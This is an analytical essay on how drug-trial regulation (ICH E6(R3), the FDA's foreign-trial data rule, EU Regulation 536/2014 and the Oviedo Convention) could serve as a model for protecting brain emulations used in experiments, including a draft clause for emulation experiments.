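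The ICH adopted the rewritten guideline, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025. It is organised around "quality by design", which means identifying in advance what matters most for participants' safety and for reliable results, and concentrating effort there. At the end of February, Kim and Livornese (2025) reported in *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* that the FDA had not yet said whether it would publish the final text. The guideline took effect in the EU on 23 July, and the FDA published it on 9 September with a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

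A second annex covers trials that people take part in from home or a local clinic, trials built into ordinary care, and trials that use existing data such as health records. The ICH adopted it on 3 June 2026, and according to EMA it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027.

Even with willing regulators, then, 26 months passed between the consultation draft of E6(R3) and its first day in force in the EU. An emulation standard that took this long could be out of date by the time it took effect. The structure of E6(R3), which puts lasting principles in the core and practical detail in annexes, offers a partial remedy. A sponsor may depart from the annexes if it can justify doing so and still fulfil the principles. An emulation standard could likewise make approval before the first run a principle and leave the technical definition of an edit to an annex.

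### What the guideline demands

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) applies to trials of medicines whose results a sponsor intends to submit to regulators. Before a trial starts, the sponsor needs enough evidence from laboratory work or earlier studies to justify exposing people to the planned dose for the planned time. It must also identify the main risks and consider how likely, detectable and serious each harm would be. The sponsor may appoint an independent committee to review the data periodically and recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

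A sponsor can hand tasks to contractors, but it remains responsible for those tasks and must oversee whatever the contractors subcontract. Its agreements should allow both domestic and foreign regulators to inspect the contractors' records and facilities. Applied to emulations, these rules would make a firm responsible for what happened on rented servers. The server company would have to accept foreign inspections in its contract before the first emulation was run.

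The investigator needs written approval from an ethics committee before starting, and must then follow the approved plan, departing from it only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. Investigators report serious harms to the sponsor at once and arrange medical care for people the trial has injured. If a participant wants to withdraw, the investigator may ask why and try to resolve the problem, but may not interfere with the decision. If the trial ends early, participants should still get appropriate treatment and follow-up.

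Nobody had this job in the worked example. The engineers who ran the 400 variants presumably worked for the firm that wanted the result. In a drug trial, the sponsor usually pays for the work, but the investigator is at least a separate person with separate duties.

The ethics committee should have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one from outside the institution. Only members who are independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The committee examines the trial plan, the consent documents, the recruitment methods and any payments to participants, and it reviews the trial again at intervals that depend on the risk. It can also suspend or withdraw approval. Such a committee would have seen the firm's plan for 400 variants before any ran. It should also have heard about the first case of severe distress, because investigators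 must promptly report new information that may affect participants' safety.

E6(R3) adds a section on data governance for sponsors and investigators. Staff should record each event when it happens, and each record should show who made it. Corrections must leave the original entry readable. Nobody should disable the audit trail, the log of who changed what and when. Staff may edit the log only in rare cases, for example to remove a participant's personal details, and must record why. Computer systems need access controls, backups and security testing. Sponsors and investigators must also validate the systems by testing that they do what the trial needs. How thoroughly they do this depends partly on how much a system could affect participants' rights, safety and well-being.

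The ICH wrote these rules for systems that hold information about participants, but in an emulation experiment the system would also hold the participant. Anyone with permission to change a file could then alter the participant's mind, and a routine software update might alter how the participant feels. E6(R3) allows sponsors to destroy data permanently once regulations no longer require them to keep it, which is sensible for blood-pressure readings but dangerous for the saved state of an emulation. A drafter could borrow the logging rules almost unchanged, but would need separate rules for files that are themselves participants.

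### Why sponsors follow a guideline that binds nobody

The FDA wrote in the Federal Register that the E6 guidance "is not binding on FDA or the public". A sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the law, but following the guideline is safer than trying to prove that another method does. Most sponsors follow E6, partly because the law refers to the standard that E6 describes. Twomey notes that in the EU, trial data submitted to support a marketing application must by law comply with GCP, and since 2008 the FDA's rule on foreign trials has referred to GCP instead of the Declaration of Helsinki.

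Sponsors also save money. The stated objective of E6 is to help regulators accept one another's trial data, and the FDA credits ICH guidelines with substantially reducing duplicate clinical studies. As an invented example, suppose a trial costs $60 million and meeting the common standard adds 10%. One compliant trial would cost $66 million, while separate trials for three regulators would cost $180 million. Savings like these would give companies a reason to help write a standard that makes each trial more expensive.

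Contracts also spread the standard. Under E6(R3), sponsors should obtain agreement from investigators, and from contractors where relevant, to work in compliance with GCP. A hospital that ignores the guideline may therefore breach its contract, even in a country whose law does not mention the guideline.

Regulators have reasons of their own to adopt E6. According to SBE News, an authority must implement at least three guidelines before it can join the ICH: E6, one on testing the stability of medicines, and one on manufacturing their active ingredients. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025. Membership has also carried prestige. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported that the World Health Organization's label for trusted regulators depended directly on ICH membership, though the WHO was then proposing to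 change the definition. Non-members often adopt ideas from ICH guidelines too, according to ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineers.

When a country adopts E6 and somebody inspects the trials there, sponsors have less to gain from ethics dumping, the practice of moving a trial to escape the rules. The ICH spread E6 by offering regulators membership and companies access to several large markets with one set of data, rather than by persuading every government that trial participants deserve protection.

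### A standard for data or for ethics?

Critics often say that GCP is mainly a quality standard for data, written by regulators and the industry they regulate, with less ethical content than the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, first adopted the declaration in 1964. It addresses justice as well as consent and safety, including when researchers may give a placebo to someone who could have had a proven treatment, and what participants should receive after a trial. E6(R3) lists 22 things that investigators should explain to participants where they apply, but access to the drug after the trial is not among them.

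Critics can also point to the history of the latest revision, E6(R3). Much of the pressure for change came from people who found GCP too burdensome, and the FDA classed its publication of the new text as deregulatory under a presidential order. Sponsors should consider patients' views when they plan a trial, but no patients' organisation was among the ICH's founders.

Defenders of GCP can point to its first principle, which requires trials to follow the ethical principles that originate in the Declaration of Helsinki. GCP also places participants' rights, safety and well-being above the interests of science and society. Defenders can add that only regulators sign the final text. Good data is an ethical matter too, because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. In practice, an inspector can check whether a participant signed a consent form before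 the first dose, but would find it much harder to check whether a trial was fair to a poor community.

This answers the charge that GCP ignores ethics, but it doesn't fully answer the narrower complaint that GCP takes its ethics from another document and saves its most detailed requirements for running trials and keeping records. That gap would matter more for emulations. A firm could validate its software and log every distressed run accurately while still treating the emulations cruelly. Only the ethics committee could stop it, and the committee would have no agreed principles to apply. Emulations have no equivalent of the Declaration of Helsinki, which doctors had been debating and revising for more than 30 years when the ICH adopted E6.

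### What an emulation standard would lack

The ICH's founding regulators already decided which medicines companies could sell in their countries, so they had something to offer one another. No regulator has a comparable role for emulations. The closest is probably a drug regulator that receives results from emulated patients as laboratory evidence for a new medicine. It could set conditions on those experiments without waiting for a new agency, but it would have no obvious authority over an emulation that a firm sells as an office worker.

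Emulation developers may also be less interested in mutual acceptance than drug companies. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting and treating patients again. The expensive parts of emulation are likely to be scanning the brain and building the model, which a firm needs to do only once, so repeating an experiment for a second regulator would mostly take compute. Developers might still want a common standard if it gave them a single licence for several markets, or if the alternative was a patchwork of bans. The ethical case for mutual acceptance would be stronger than in medicine, because each unnecessary repeat could mean another few hundred subjects.

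Regulators would also need agreed measures of distress. In a drug trial, patients complain, doctors examine them, and laboratories test their blood. Nobody has an accepted way to tell whether an emulation is suffering, and the developer can edit the signs. Regulators could agree on a procedure first, requiring the developer to state before the first run which signs it will treat as distress and at what point it will stop, and to have the ethics committee approve both. This would prevent the developer from deciding afterwards that a bad run didn't count, though it wouldn't show what the emulation feels. Regulators would have to publish a minimum list of signs, or developers would choose ones that rarely appear.

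### A small club or a broad agreement

A group drafting an emulation standard would have to decide whether to start with a few regions and admit others later, as the ICH did, or wait for most countries to take part.

The case for waiting is that emulation experiments are easy to move. If five countries adopt a standard, a developer can rent servers in a sixth. Countries that had no part in the drafting may also suspect, with some reason, that the rules protect the founders' own companies. In 1996 a handful of rich regions wrote standards that would shape trials in many other places.

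But waiting also has drawbacks. ICH guidelines need consensus, so each additional country that joins the drafting adds another set of objections. The states that negotiated the Oviedo Convention could not even agree on who counts as "everyone", and a worldwide negotiation over the status of emulations would surely be harder. Meanwhile, developers would settle in permissive countries, whose governments would then have an industry to defend.

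A small club looks better, as long as it includes the countries where developers expect to find most of their customers. E6 spread because companies wanted to sell in the founders' markets and other regulators wanted to join the founders. A club of countries with strict views and few buyers would have little to offer. From the start, the club should correct two features of the ICH by publishing its conditions for joining and giving votes to people with no commercial interest in emulation. Starting early also helps because companies have less to lose from a strict rule, and so less reason to fight it, while nobody is selling human emulations.

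### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

Some people who worry about emulations would not want a common, officially enforced standard. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that competing protectors would probably serve emulations better than a central authority. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only they can supply it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation that depends on its developer to keep existing fits this definition very closely. Vulnerability decreases if more parties can supply what is needed, if the need is less important, or if the supplier has less discretion.

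Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo develop into a person, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device that can alter that person's mind or kill them. Balthasar could accept if everybody always acted justly, but should refuse if everybody were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions make it in his interest to behave well. Chomanski's main point is that regulators and inspectors are as imperfect as Balthasar, so transferring the power to them doesn't help much.

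As evidence, he cites several studies which found that compulsory reporting of suspected child abuse, and investigations by child protection services, had no effect on children's well-being. He also cites one very critical legal study of research ethics boards and several papers which conclude that nobody has workable criteria for judging the boards' performance. He expects companies to capture any authority that licenses the making of emulations, because the licences would be valuable.

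Chomanski's alternative assumes that emulations can do paid work. They could then buy protection from competing agencies and switch if they were unhappy. Each agency would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations elsewhere, as potential customers. Emulations might also be free to choose their citizenship, and governments might then compete for their taxes by offering good conditions. A developer could try to hide its emulations, but Chomanski replies that secrecy would hamper any system of protection. He adds that agencies would have an incentive to find hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. He describes this as a sketch and concludes only that people should be more optimistic about decentralised solutions.

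The proposal fits a settled population of working emulations better than experiments. In the worked example, none of the 400 variants had wages, a contract or any way to contact an agency, and most existed for a single run. Only the winner does paid work, and the firm keeps the money. A developer could also edit an emulation until it did not want protection. Even a variant that found an agency could not simply leave, because moving a program to another computer normally means copying it, and the firm would still have the original.

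The market would work only if some authority gave emulations the right to earn, make contracts, contact outsiders and leave, and forced developers to respect those rights. Chomanski's agencies therefore depend on the kind of enforcement he distrusts. His evidence is also weaker than it appears. If nobody can measure how well ethics committees work, we don't know that they fail, and protection agencies for emulations have no record. The findings on child protection are more troubling, but they don't show that children would do better if they had to hire their own protectors.

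The ICH's system is also less centralised than the authority Chomanski criticises. The ICH enforces nothing. Many ethics committees review trials, and each regulator decides whether to accept the data, so a company that captured one regulator would still have to satisfy the others. Chomanski's argument is more useful as advice on how to enforce a common standard. It is a reason to let several bodies inspect the same developer and to give emulations a way to contact somebody outside the firm.

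Chomanski admits that his market would probably not work for animal emulations, which could not sign contracts or easily communicate their choices. He has little faith in existing animal law either, because the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars think officials under-enforce the rest. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would pay people to look for abuse but, as he points out, it would also give them a financial interest in abuse occurring. He hopes developers' liability insurers might limit that incentive.

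Such lawsuits could also help human emulations that exist only for one experiment. But governments that want to attract emulation research could narrow their definition of abuse until no lawsuit would succeed. Chomanski raises this problem in a footnote and is not sure how anyone could solve it. Competition between jurisdictions protects emulations only if they choose where to live, but in an experiment the developer chooses for them.

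## Refusing results that break the standard: the FDA's conditions for foreign trial data

A developer has more choice about where it runs its experiments than about where its customers are. Since 1975, the FDA has used this to influence foreign trials that it has no power to stop. A drug company needs the agency's licence to enter what UNC Bioethics' *The FDA and Helsinki* calls a "lucrative" market, and the FDA will not count a foreign trial towards a licence unless it met the agency's conditions.

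### Which studies the rule covers

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company normally has to file an investigational new drug application (IND). Ayalew, an FDA official, explains in the talk *International Clinical Trials* that an IND is a request for permission to ship the drug across state lines for use in trials. A company testing abroad doesn't need an IND, but if it files one, it must meet all the IND requirements unless the FDA waives them. If it doesn't file one but later wants to use the results in the United States, it must satisfy section 312.120 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in the FDA's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*.

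Section 312.120 applies only when a sponsor submits a study to support an IND or an application to market a drug, so a company that never files in the United States can ignore it. The FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008), the notice that introduced the current rule, estimated that 115 companies a year submitted about 575 such studies and that the paperwork would take 32 hours per study.

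In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) points out that many companies first test a drug on people in China without an IND. The FDA learns of such a trial only if the sponsor later submits the data. By then the participants have taken the drug, and nobody can undo any harm. The rule therefore protects participants only to the extent that sponsors consider it before they start.

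### The two conditions

The FDA accepts a well-designed and well-conducted foreign study if the sponsor followed good clinical practice (GCP) and the agency can validate the data by inspecting the site when it thinks that necessary.

The regulation has its own short definition of GCP, which requires, among other things, an ethics committee's approval and continuing review, and documented consent. It allows research without consent in life-threatening situations only if the committee finds in advance that consent is not feasible and that there are other safeguards.

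The definition does not mention ICH E6. The FDA explained in 2008 that it left E6 out because others could change the document, some countries use comparable standards, and E6 is too detailed for a regulation. A study that follows E6 meets the GCP condition, but the sponsor still has to file evidence of compliance, not just declare it.

The FDA is also flexible about ethics committees. A committee needs a reasonable number of members with suitable qualifications, but it need not follow American membership rules or have the host country's approval. One commenter objected that committee review guarantees nothing unless the rule states which guidelines the committee must follow. The agency replied that different procedures can protect people equally well. That answer is reasonable in medicine, but committees have no agreed principles to apply to emulations, so one in a permissive country could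 approve the 400 variants in the worked example without considering whether they can suffer.

The inspection condition matters even if no inspector ever visits, because a sponsor that works where inspectors cannot go risks having its data refused. If foreign law forbids a hospital from disclosing its records, the sponsor can request a waiver, but it must agree with the FDA on another way to validate the data.

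### What the sponsor files

The sponsor must describe what it did to ensure that the study conformed to GCP. The regulation lists eleven items, which the table groups together. The right-hand column is an inference about what a regulator would need in an emulation experiment.

| What a drug sponsor files | Possible equivalent for emulations |
|---|---|
| The investigator's qualifications and a description of the facilities | Who ran the emulations, on whose computers and in which country |
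| A detailed summary of the plan and results, with case records on request | The plan and the outcome of every run, including deleted copies |
| A description of the drug | The scan the emulation came from and every edit to it |
| Evidence that a study of effectiveness was adequate and well controlled | Evidence that the emulation predicts what the developer claims |
| The ethics committee's name and address, a statement that it qualifies, and a summary of its decision | The same, with the number of copies it approved |
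| How participants consented and what incentives they received | Consent from the source person and from the copies |
| How the sponsor monitored the study and trained the investigators | Who watched for distress, and who could stop a run |

The FDA relaxed some of these requirements after companies commented on the draft. The draft would have required sponsors to submit the names and qualifications of committee members. The final rule lets them keep those details on file, partly because some committees withhold them for privacy. Continuing review by the committee is compulsory, but sponsors need not submit evidence of it. The same exemption would be a mistake for emulation experiments, because a firm could obtain approval for ten copies, make 400, and still file a truthful summary of the committee's original decision.

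A sponsor can ask the FDA to waive any of the requirements, including GCP, and the agency may agree if a waiver would be in the interest of public health. One commenter feared that this would put public health ahead of the people in foreign trials. The agency replied that it wanted discretion to avoid inappropriate results, chiefly for studies that began under the old rule. According to FDA guidance (2012), sponsors rarely ask for waivers.

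Sponsors must keep their records for two years after the FDA decides on a marketing application or, if they never apply to market the drug, for two years after they submit an IND. That is short even for medicine, where some harms take longer to appear. Under the same rule, a developer could lawfully destroy the only record of what it did to a saved emulation decades before the emulation was run again.

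### Approval on foreign data alone

Another section, 21 CFR 314.106, lets the FDA approve a drug tested only outside the United States if the data apply to the American population and American medical practice, investigators of recognised competence ran the studies, and the FDA either considers the data valid without an inspection or can validate them through one. An application that does not meet all of these conditions cannot be approved on the foreign data alone.

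The requirement that data apply to American patients would be a problem for developers of emulated patients. Four hundred copies of one volunteer would show how a single brain responds under 400 sets of conditions, but little about how other people would respond. A regulator that applied section 314.106 strictly would want emulations of many different people. This would improve the evidence, but it would also require more source people and probably more emulations that could suffer.

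### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration of Helsinki

The regulation originally referred to the Declaration of Helsinki instead of GCP. According to the FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2004), which proposed the current rule, the agency wrote the 1964 Declaration into its rules in 1975, then substituted newer versions in 1981 and 1991. From 1991 the regulation reproduced the 1989 text in full, and sponsors had to follow that text or the host country's law, whichever gave participants greater protection. GCP replaced this requirement on 27 October 2008.

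The agency gave three reasons. First, standards had developed since 1991, and GCP described the duties of sponsors and investigators in more detail than the Declaration did. Second, GCP would give more assurance of data quality, since the Declaration condemns badly designed trials without explaining how to run good ones. Third, the World Medical Association could revise the Declaration without the FDA's agreement, and a new version might conflict with American law or confuse sponsors.

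The last reason arose from a dispute about two paragraphs that the association added in 2000. Paragraph 29 required researchers to test a new treatment against the best existing one, and allowed placebos where no proven treatment existed. Paragraph 30 called for every participant to have access, after the study, to the best treatment it identified. Wolinsky (2006), in *The battle of Helsinki*, reported that the FDA was reacting to these paragraphs in particular. The agency wrote in 2008 that it could not endorse the 2000 version. It considered paragraph 29 inconsistent with the legal test for drug trials, and paragraph 30 a matter of health policy outside its mission.

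Critics thought the FDA was lowering the ethical standard. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* accused the agency of a long campaign to weaken the Declaration as an international standard. *Helsinki Discords* (2009), a commentary in *The Lancet* by Jonathan Kimmelman, Charles Weijer and Eric Meslin, objected to the FDA's decision to abandon the Declaration as the ethical basis for international trials. McGill University's notice, *Change in FDA's ethical guidelines for clinical trials troubling*, took the word "troubling" from the commentary. Global Bioethics Blog's *The FDA ditches the Declaration of Helsinki* (2008) complained that GCP lacked rules on placebos, access to the drug after the trial, conflicts of interest and the publication of results, and called it "ethics-lite".

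The FDA answered that other American rules already covered investigators' financial interests and the publication of some results. It added that the Declaration had never been a condition for trials under an IND, so foreign trials would now face a standard comparable to the domestic one.

The agency was right not to let an outside body rewrite its regulations, but this did not oblige it to drop the Declaration. The old regulation contained a fixed text, which no later revision could alter. Several commenters suggested requiring both documents, and the agency's reply did not show that following both was impossible. Its stronger reason for dropping the Declaration was that it disagreed with the newer version about placebos and access to treatment after trials. *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, a survey of national drug regulators, found that they regard the Declaration as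 a minimum ethical standard, and an FDA bulletin still describes it as a "cornerstone document".

A drafter of emulation rules could avoid this dispute by writing a short list of ethical duties into the regulation and leaving the technical detail to a separate standard. The list should include the old rule's preference for whichever law gives more protection. The FDA removed that clause, reasoning that host countries can enforce their own laws, but a country that protects emulations well may have trouble enforcing its laws against a firm that has moved its files to another country.

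Even a good list would not give victims a remedy, because refusing a company's data hurts the company without compensating them. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Global trials call for global ethics, says NEJM study* (2009) reported that the health lawyer George Annas thought the 2008 change had done little to improve matters. He cited Pfizer's 1996 trial of the antibiotic Trovan on children with meningitis in Nigeria. When families sued in the United States, Pfizer at first persuaded a court that no international rule required its doctors to obtain informed consent, though an appeals court later revived the case.

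### Data that do not count but still matter

Under section 312.120, the FDA will not accept a non-compliant study as support for an application, but it will still examine the data. Sponsors must submit such studies along with the others and should identify them as non-compliant. In its 2004 proposal, the agency explained that it considers all data relevant to a drug's safe use, even data from trials that did not follow GCP.

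Suppose a sponsor tests a heart drug on 300 people abroad without an ethics committee's approval. The drug seems to work, but four participants develop liver failure. Under the rules as written, the sponsor cannot use the trial to show that the drug works, but the FDA's reviewers would still take the liver failures into account, which could hurt the application.

The case for looking at the data is that the sponsor's misconduct would otherwise harm patients. A reviewer who ignored the liver failures might approve a drug that the sponsor knew was dangerous. Other researchers might then repeat the trial and injure more people to learn what the sponsor already knew. Refusing to look would also give sponsors another reason to hide bad results.

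The opposing argument is that refusing the data deters abuse. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist whose exposé of unethical studies helped bring about modern research rules, argued that journals should not publish improperly obtained data, however valuable. He compared this to courts' refusal to hear illegally seized evidence, and thought fewer researchers would do such experiments if they knew nobody would publish the results. By this reasoning, any official use of such data slightly increases the incentive for further abuse. Reviewers may also find it hard to disregard good results once they have seen them.

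The FDA has the stronger argument on safety evidence, because the patients who would take the drug did nothing wrong. Evidence that can only count against a product also gives sponsors little reason to break the rules. But the regulation doesn't stop a sponsor from using what it learns. In the heart-drug example, the company now knows which dose seems to work and can design a smaller, compliant trial around it. The FDA would accept the new trial, so the company would benefit from the unethical one even though it never counted as support.

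Section 312.120 is a weak form of what lawyers might call a reliance test, a rule that bars a product only if its maker relies on the forbidden experiment to get it approved. Such a test works best when the forbidden experiment is the only way to get the evidence, but the main use of emulations may be as a cheap way to decide which evidence to gather, and there the test works badly. A company could screen 50 drugs on emulated patients in a permissive country, drop the 49 that looked worst, and submit only properly conducted studies of the remaining one. The FDA's refusal to accept the screening data would not affect the company, because it never meant to submit them.

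Regulators could deter violations better by examining all the results for signs of danger while still punishing the developer, whether by fining it, delaying its application or refusing its other products for a time. For emulations, they would also need to ensure that producing safety evidence did not make a harmful experiment acceptable. Otherwise, developers would label their harmful experiments safety tests.

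### The European version

Article 25(5) of the EU's clinical trials law, Regulation 536/2014, also sets a condition for foreign data. If a sponsor applying to run a trial in the EU cites an earlier trial conducted elsewhere, that trial must have followed principles equivalent to the regulation's on participants' rights and safety and on the reliability of the data. "Equivalent" leaves regulators room for judgement, as the FDA's definition of GCP does, but they must compare the trial's principles with those of a whole law rather than one paragraph.

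The EU rule is stricter about what happens to non-compliant data. Article 25(7) bars assessors from considering such data when they decide whether to authorise a trial. Read literally, the rule would make them disregard warning signs as well as favourable results, although it is hard to believe an assessor would knowingly approve a dangerous trial. Separate EU legislation covers permission to sell a medicine and requires the applicant to state that its foreign trials met the EU's ethical requirements.

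Under Article 25(6), sponsors may cite a newer trial only if they entered it in a public register before it began. This rule would suit emulations well. An emulation developer bound by it could not run 400 variants in secret, pick the best result, and present that run as the experiment, though it could still use the secret runs to decide what to register.

### How often regulators refuse

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often regulators have refused foreign data on ethical rather than quality grounds. *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings* states that the Declaration led the FDA to reject data from countries whose ethical and safety standards differed from American ones, but gives no figures. A count would be difficult to compile because the grounds overlap. A clinic without consent forms may have wronged its participants, and an inspector may also doubt that the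 participants exist. A count would also miss sponsors who expected a refusal and either behaved better or never filed the study.

The best-known refusal of recent years was over whether the results applied to American patients, not over ethics. The American company Eli Lilly had paid $200 million upfront for the rights outside China to sintilimab, a drug from the Chinese company Innovent that helps the immune system attack tumours. The companies sought approval for lung cancer based on a trial conducted only in China, which compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. In February 2022 an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that they should first run further trials to show that the results applied to American patients and medical practice. The next month the agency declined to approve the drug.

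The FDA objected that the trial had taken place in a single country and had measured the time before the cancer progressed, when the agency wanted evidence that patients lived longer. The comparison was also out of date for the United States, where doctors were already adding a similar immunotherapy drug to chemotherapy. The companies faced the cost of a large new trial in several countries and years of delay in a market where rivals were already selling. Other sponsors had reason to pay attention, since Citeline's *US FDA's Foreign Data Policy Faces Its Greatest Test* reported that at least four new drugs under FDA review had pivotal data only from China.

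The FDA could also have objected to the outdated comparison on ethical grounds. Under paragraph 29 of the Declaration, researchers should not give participants a treatment worse than the best current one, although it is debatable which treatment that was for patients in China when the trial began. The FDA treated the matter mainly as a question about evidence. The sintilimab case therefore shows that a refusal can be very expensive for a sponsor, but it gives little reason to think that a sponsor with good data from an unethical trial would lose as much.

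The FDA does not always reject data collected only in China. In April 2025 it approved another Chinese immunotherapy drug, penpulimab, after considering a mid-stage trial run entirely in China. Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency had inspected three of that trial's investigators.

### Pressure for a stricter rule in 2026

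American politicians have recently tried to ban clinical data from certain countries instead of setting conditions on it. At the end of April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a report that would stop the FDA from considering clinical data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of investigational new drug applications, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) judged the ban unlikely to survive, and National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* (2026) notes that the language is not in the bill itself.

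Reports then emerged that three patients had died in gene therapy trials in China. In August two members of Congress asked the FDA to refuse Chinese data unless it had recently audited the trial site. The agency responded on 2 September with an editorial, *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (title as given by Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It promised more inspectors and more published information about the problems they find, and warned sponsors who rely on sites it cannot inspect to "think again". BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* also quotes the agency's concern about early trials in places where "documented human rights concerns" make it doubtful that participants consented freely.

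The editorial does not change section 312.120, but it raises an ethical concern about consent that applies even where the data are accurate. If the FDA starts to refuse studies for that reason, people drafting emulation rules will have a better precedent than sintilimab. The agency is also offering rewards, and Mondaq reports a proposal to halve the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial anchored in the United States after 1 October 2027.

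For emulations, a condition on how experiments are conducted would work better than a ban on data from named countries, because a developer could move its runs to an unlisted country as soon as a legislature published the list.

### A clause for emulation experiments

With section 312.120 as a pattern and the European registration rule added, a clause might read:

1. The regulator will count an emulation experiment in a product's favour only if an independent ethics committee approved the plan before the first run. The plan must state the number of copies and when the developer will stop.
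2. The developer must have registered the experiment publicly before the first run and followed the agreed standard, wherever the computers were.
3. The regulator must be able to check the results against a provenance record, meaning a tamper-evident record of which runs the developer made, on what, by whom and with what changes. It must also be able to inspect the site.
4. The applicant must disclose every emulation experiment that bears on the product, including any that broke the rules.
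5. The regulator may use results from a rule-breaking experiment as evidence against the product, but never in its favour.
6. The regulator may waive paperwork, but not the committee's approval or the duty to disclose.
7. The developer must keep its records for as long as any copy or saved state from the experiment exists, and for ten years afterwards.

This could work reasonably well for a company that tests an antidepressant on emulated patients and wants a drug regulator to consider the results. The duty to disclose would also cover the company that screened 50 drugs abroad, if it told the truth.

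The clause would not affect the firm in the worked example. The firm needs nobody's approval to sell the winning variant's work, so it would never submit an application for the regulator to refuse. Even if the firm admitted everything, it would face no consequences under the clause.

Drug regulators have this leverage because patients cannot tell by taking a pill whether it is safe and effective, so the law makes companies prove it before they sell. Someone who buys an emulation's reports or code can usually judge the quality directly, and no government has had a reason to demand proof. The exceptions would be work that already needs a licence. If an emulation read X-rays, for example, a medical-device regulator might ask how the firm had developed it. For ordinary office work, a legislature would have to create a new approval process or attach the condition to the sale itself.

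## Binding governments: the Oviedo Convention and its research protocol

The FDA's conditions affect a developer only when it asks the agency for something. A treaty can go further, because the states that ratify it promise to control certain conduct whether or not anyone later sells the result. Suppose the firm in the worked example had rejected and deleted all 400 of its variants. It would have had no product to sell, so no market rule could have applied. A state that had promised to protect emulations would still have had a duty to stop the experiment.

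The Oviedo Convention is the obvious medical precedent. According to the Council of Europe's *Oviedo Convention and its Protocols*, it is the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine. Additional protocols cover particular subjects, and the one on biomedical research has a rule about work abroad that is close to what an emulation treaty would need.

### What the states promise

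Article 16 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) allows research on a person only under five conditions. The person must have given documented consent, and there must be no comparably effective alternative. Both conditions also appear in the research protocol. The risks must not be out of proportion to the potential benefits, a competent body must have approved the project after an independent review of its science and ethics, and participants must know their rights. Article 17 covers people who cannot consent.

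Under Article 26, a state may restrict many of the Convention's other rights if public safety, crime prevention, public health or other people's rights make this necessary, but it may not restrict Articles 16 and 17. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Convention, the drafters also chose not to make national security, the country's economic well-being or war a general ground for restricting rights. Governments might resist a clause like this in an emulation treaty, since their armed forces and intelligence agencies could well want emulated analysts. Without it, though, a government could exempt its own laboratories, where outsiders would be least likely to discover abuse.

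Article 23 requires states to have courts that can stop an unlawful infringement at short notice, including one that is only threatened, because the harm may be irreversible. The Council of Europe commentary gives the example of a public prosecutor who acts for several people unable to defend themselves. The example fits emulations well, since a prosecutor could ask a court to stop the firm before its first run, without anyone having to find a variant capable of suing. But the prosecutor would have to know about the plan, and a firm might complete 400 short runs in an afternoon. The remedy therefore depends on an earlier duty to register the experiment or seek approval.

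Article 24 provides for compensation on terms that national law sets. Many countries make the liable party pay, while others have a collective scheme that pays regardless of individual liability. A collective scheme seems better for emulations, because the developer would hold nearly all the evidence of fault.

Article 25 requires states to provide for "appropriate" sanctions. These should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and its consequences, but the treaty sets no minimum. One state could threaten prison and another a small fine, which could influence where a developer chooses to work. An emulation treaty could set a minimum, such as a fine equal to a fixed percentage of the developer's worldwide revenue.

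### Review wherever the research takes place

Article 32 of the research protocol repeats the duty to provide sanctions. Under Article 9, an independent ethics committee must examine every project in each state where any research activity takes place. According to the Council of Europe commentary, this may include states where researchers only recruit participants. Applicants must also tell each committee where else they have submitted the project and what the outcome was. One purpose is to expose "forum shopping", the search for a country that will accept a project others consider unethical. In many countries the committee only advises, but under Article 7 no project may start until a competent body has approved it.

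An emulation experiment could involve a scan in one country, engineers in another and servers in several more, and a hosting company might move a run between data centres overnight to save on electricity. A literal reading of "any research activity" would require a review in each of these countries. That would be slow and would tempt developers to keep the whole project in one lenient country. A more practical rule might require review where the scan takes place, where the people who control the runs work, and where the developer has its head office. It could also forbid the developer from using servers in countries that the approved plan does not name.

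Article 24 of the protocol requires states to ensure that a research project is re-examined if new developments justify it. The Council of Europe commentary gives unforeseen complications affecting one or more participants as an example. Under a rule like this, the first distressed run in the worked example would have led to a review.

The protocol also requires researchers to take steps to publish their results, including negative ones, and a contract cannot remove that duty. The rule is partly meant to spare people from taking part in needless repeat studies. It would be valuable for emulations too, because if developers kept their failures secret, their rivals would repeat them on new copies.

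### Following the sponsor abroad

Article 29 extends some of these duties beyond the states that have accepted the protocol. If a sponsor or researcher within a party's jurisdiction plans to undertake or direct a project in a non-party state, they must ensure that it complies with local law and the principles behind the protocol's rules. The party must take measures to secure this where necessary. The Council of Europe commentary traces the article to fears of a practice that the European Commission called "ethics dumping" about ten years later.

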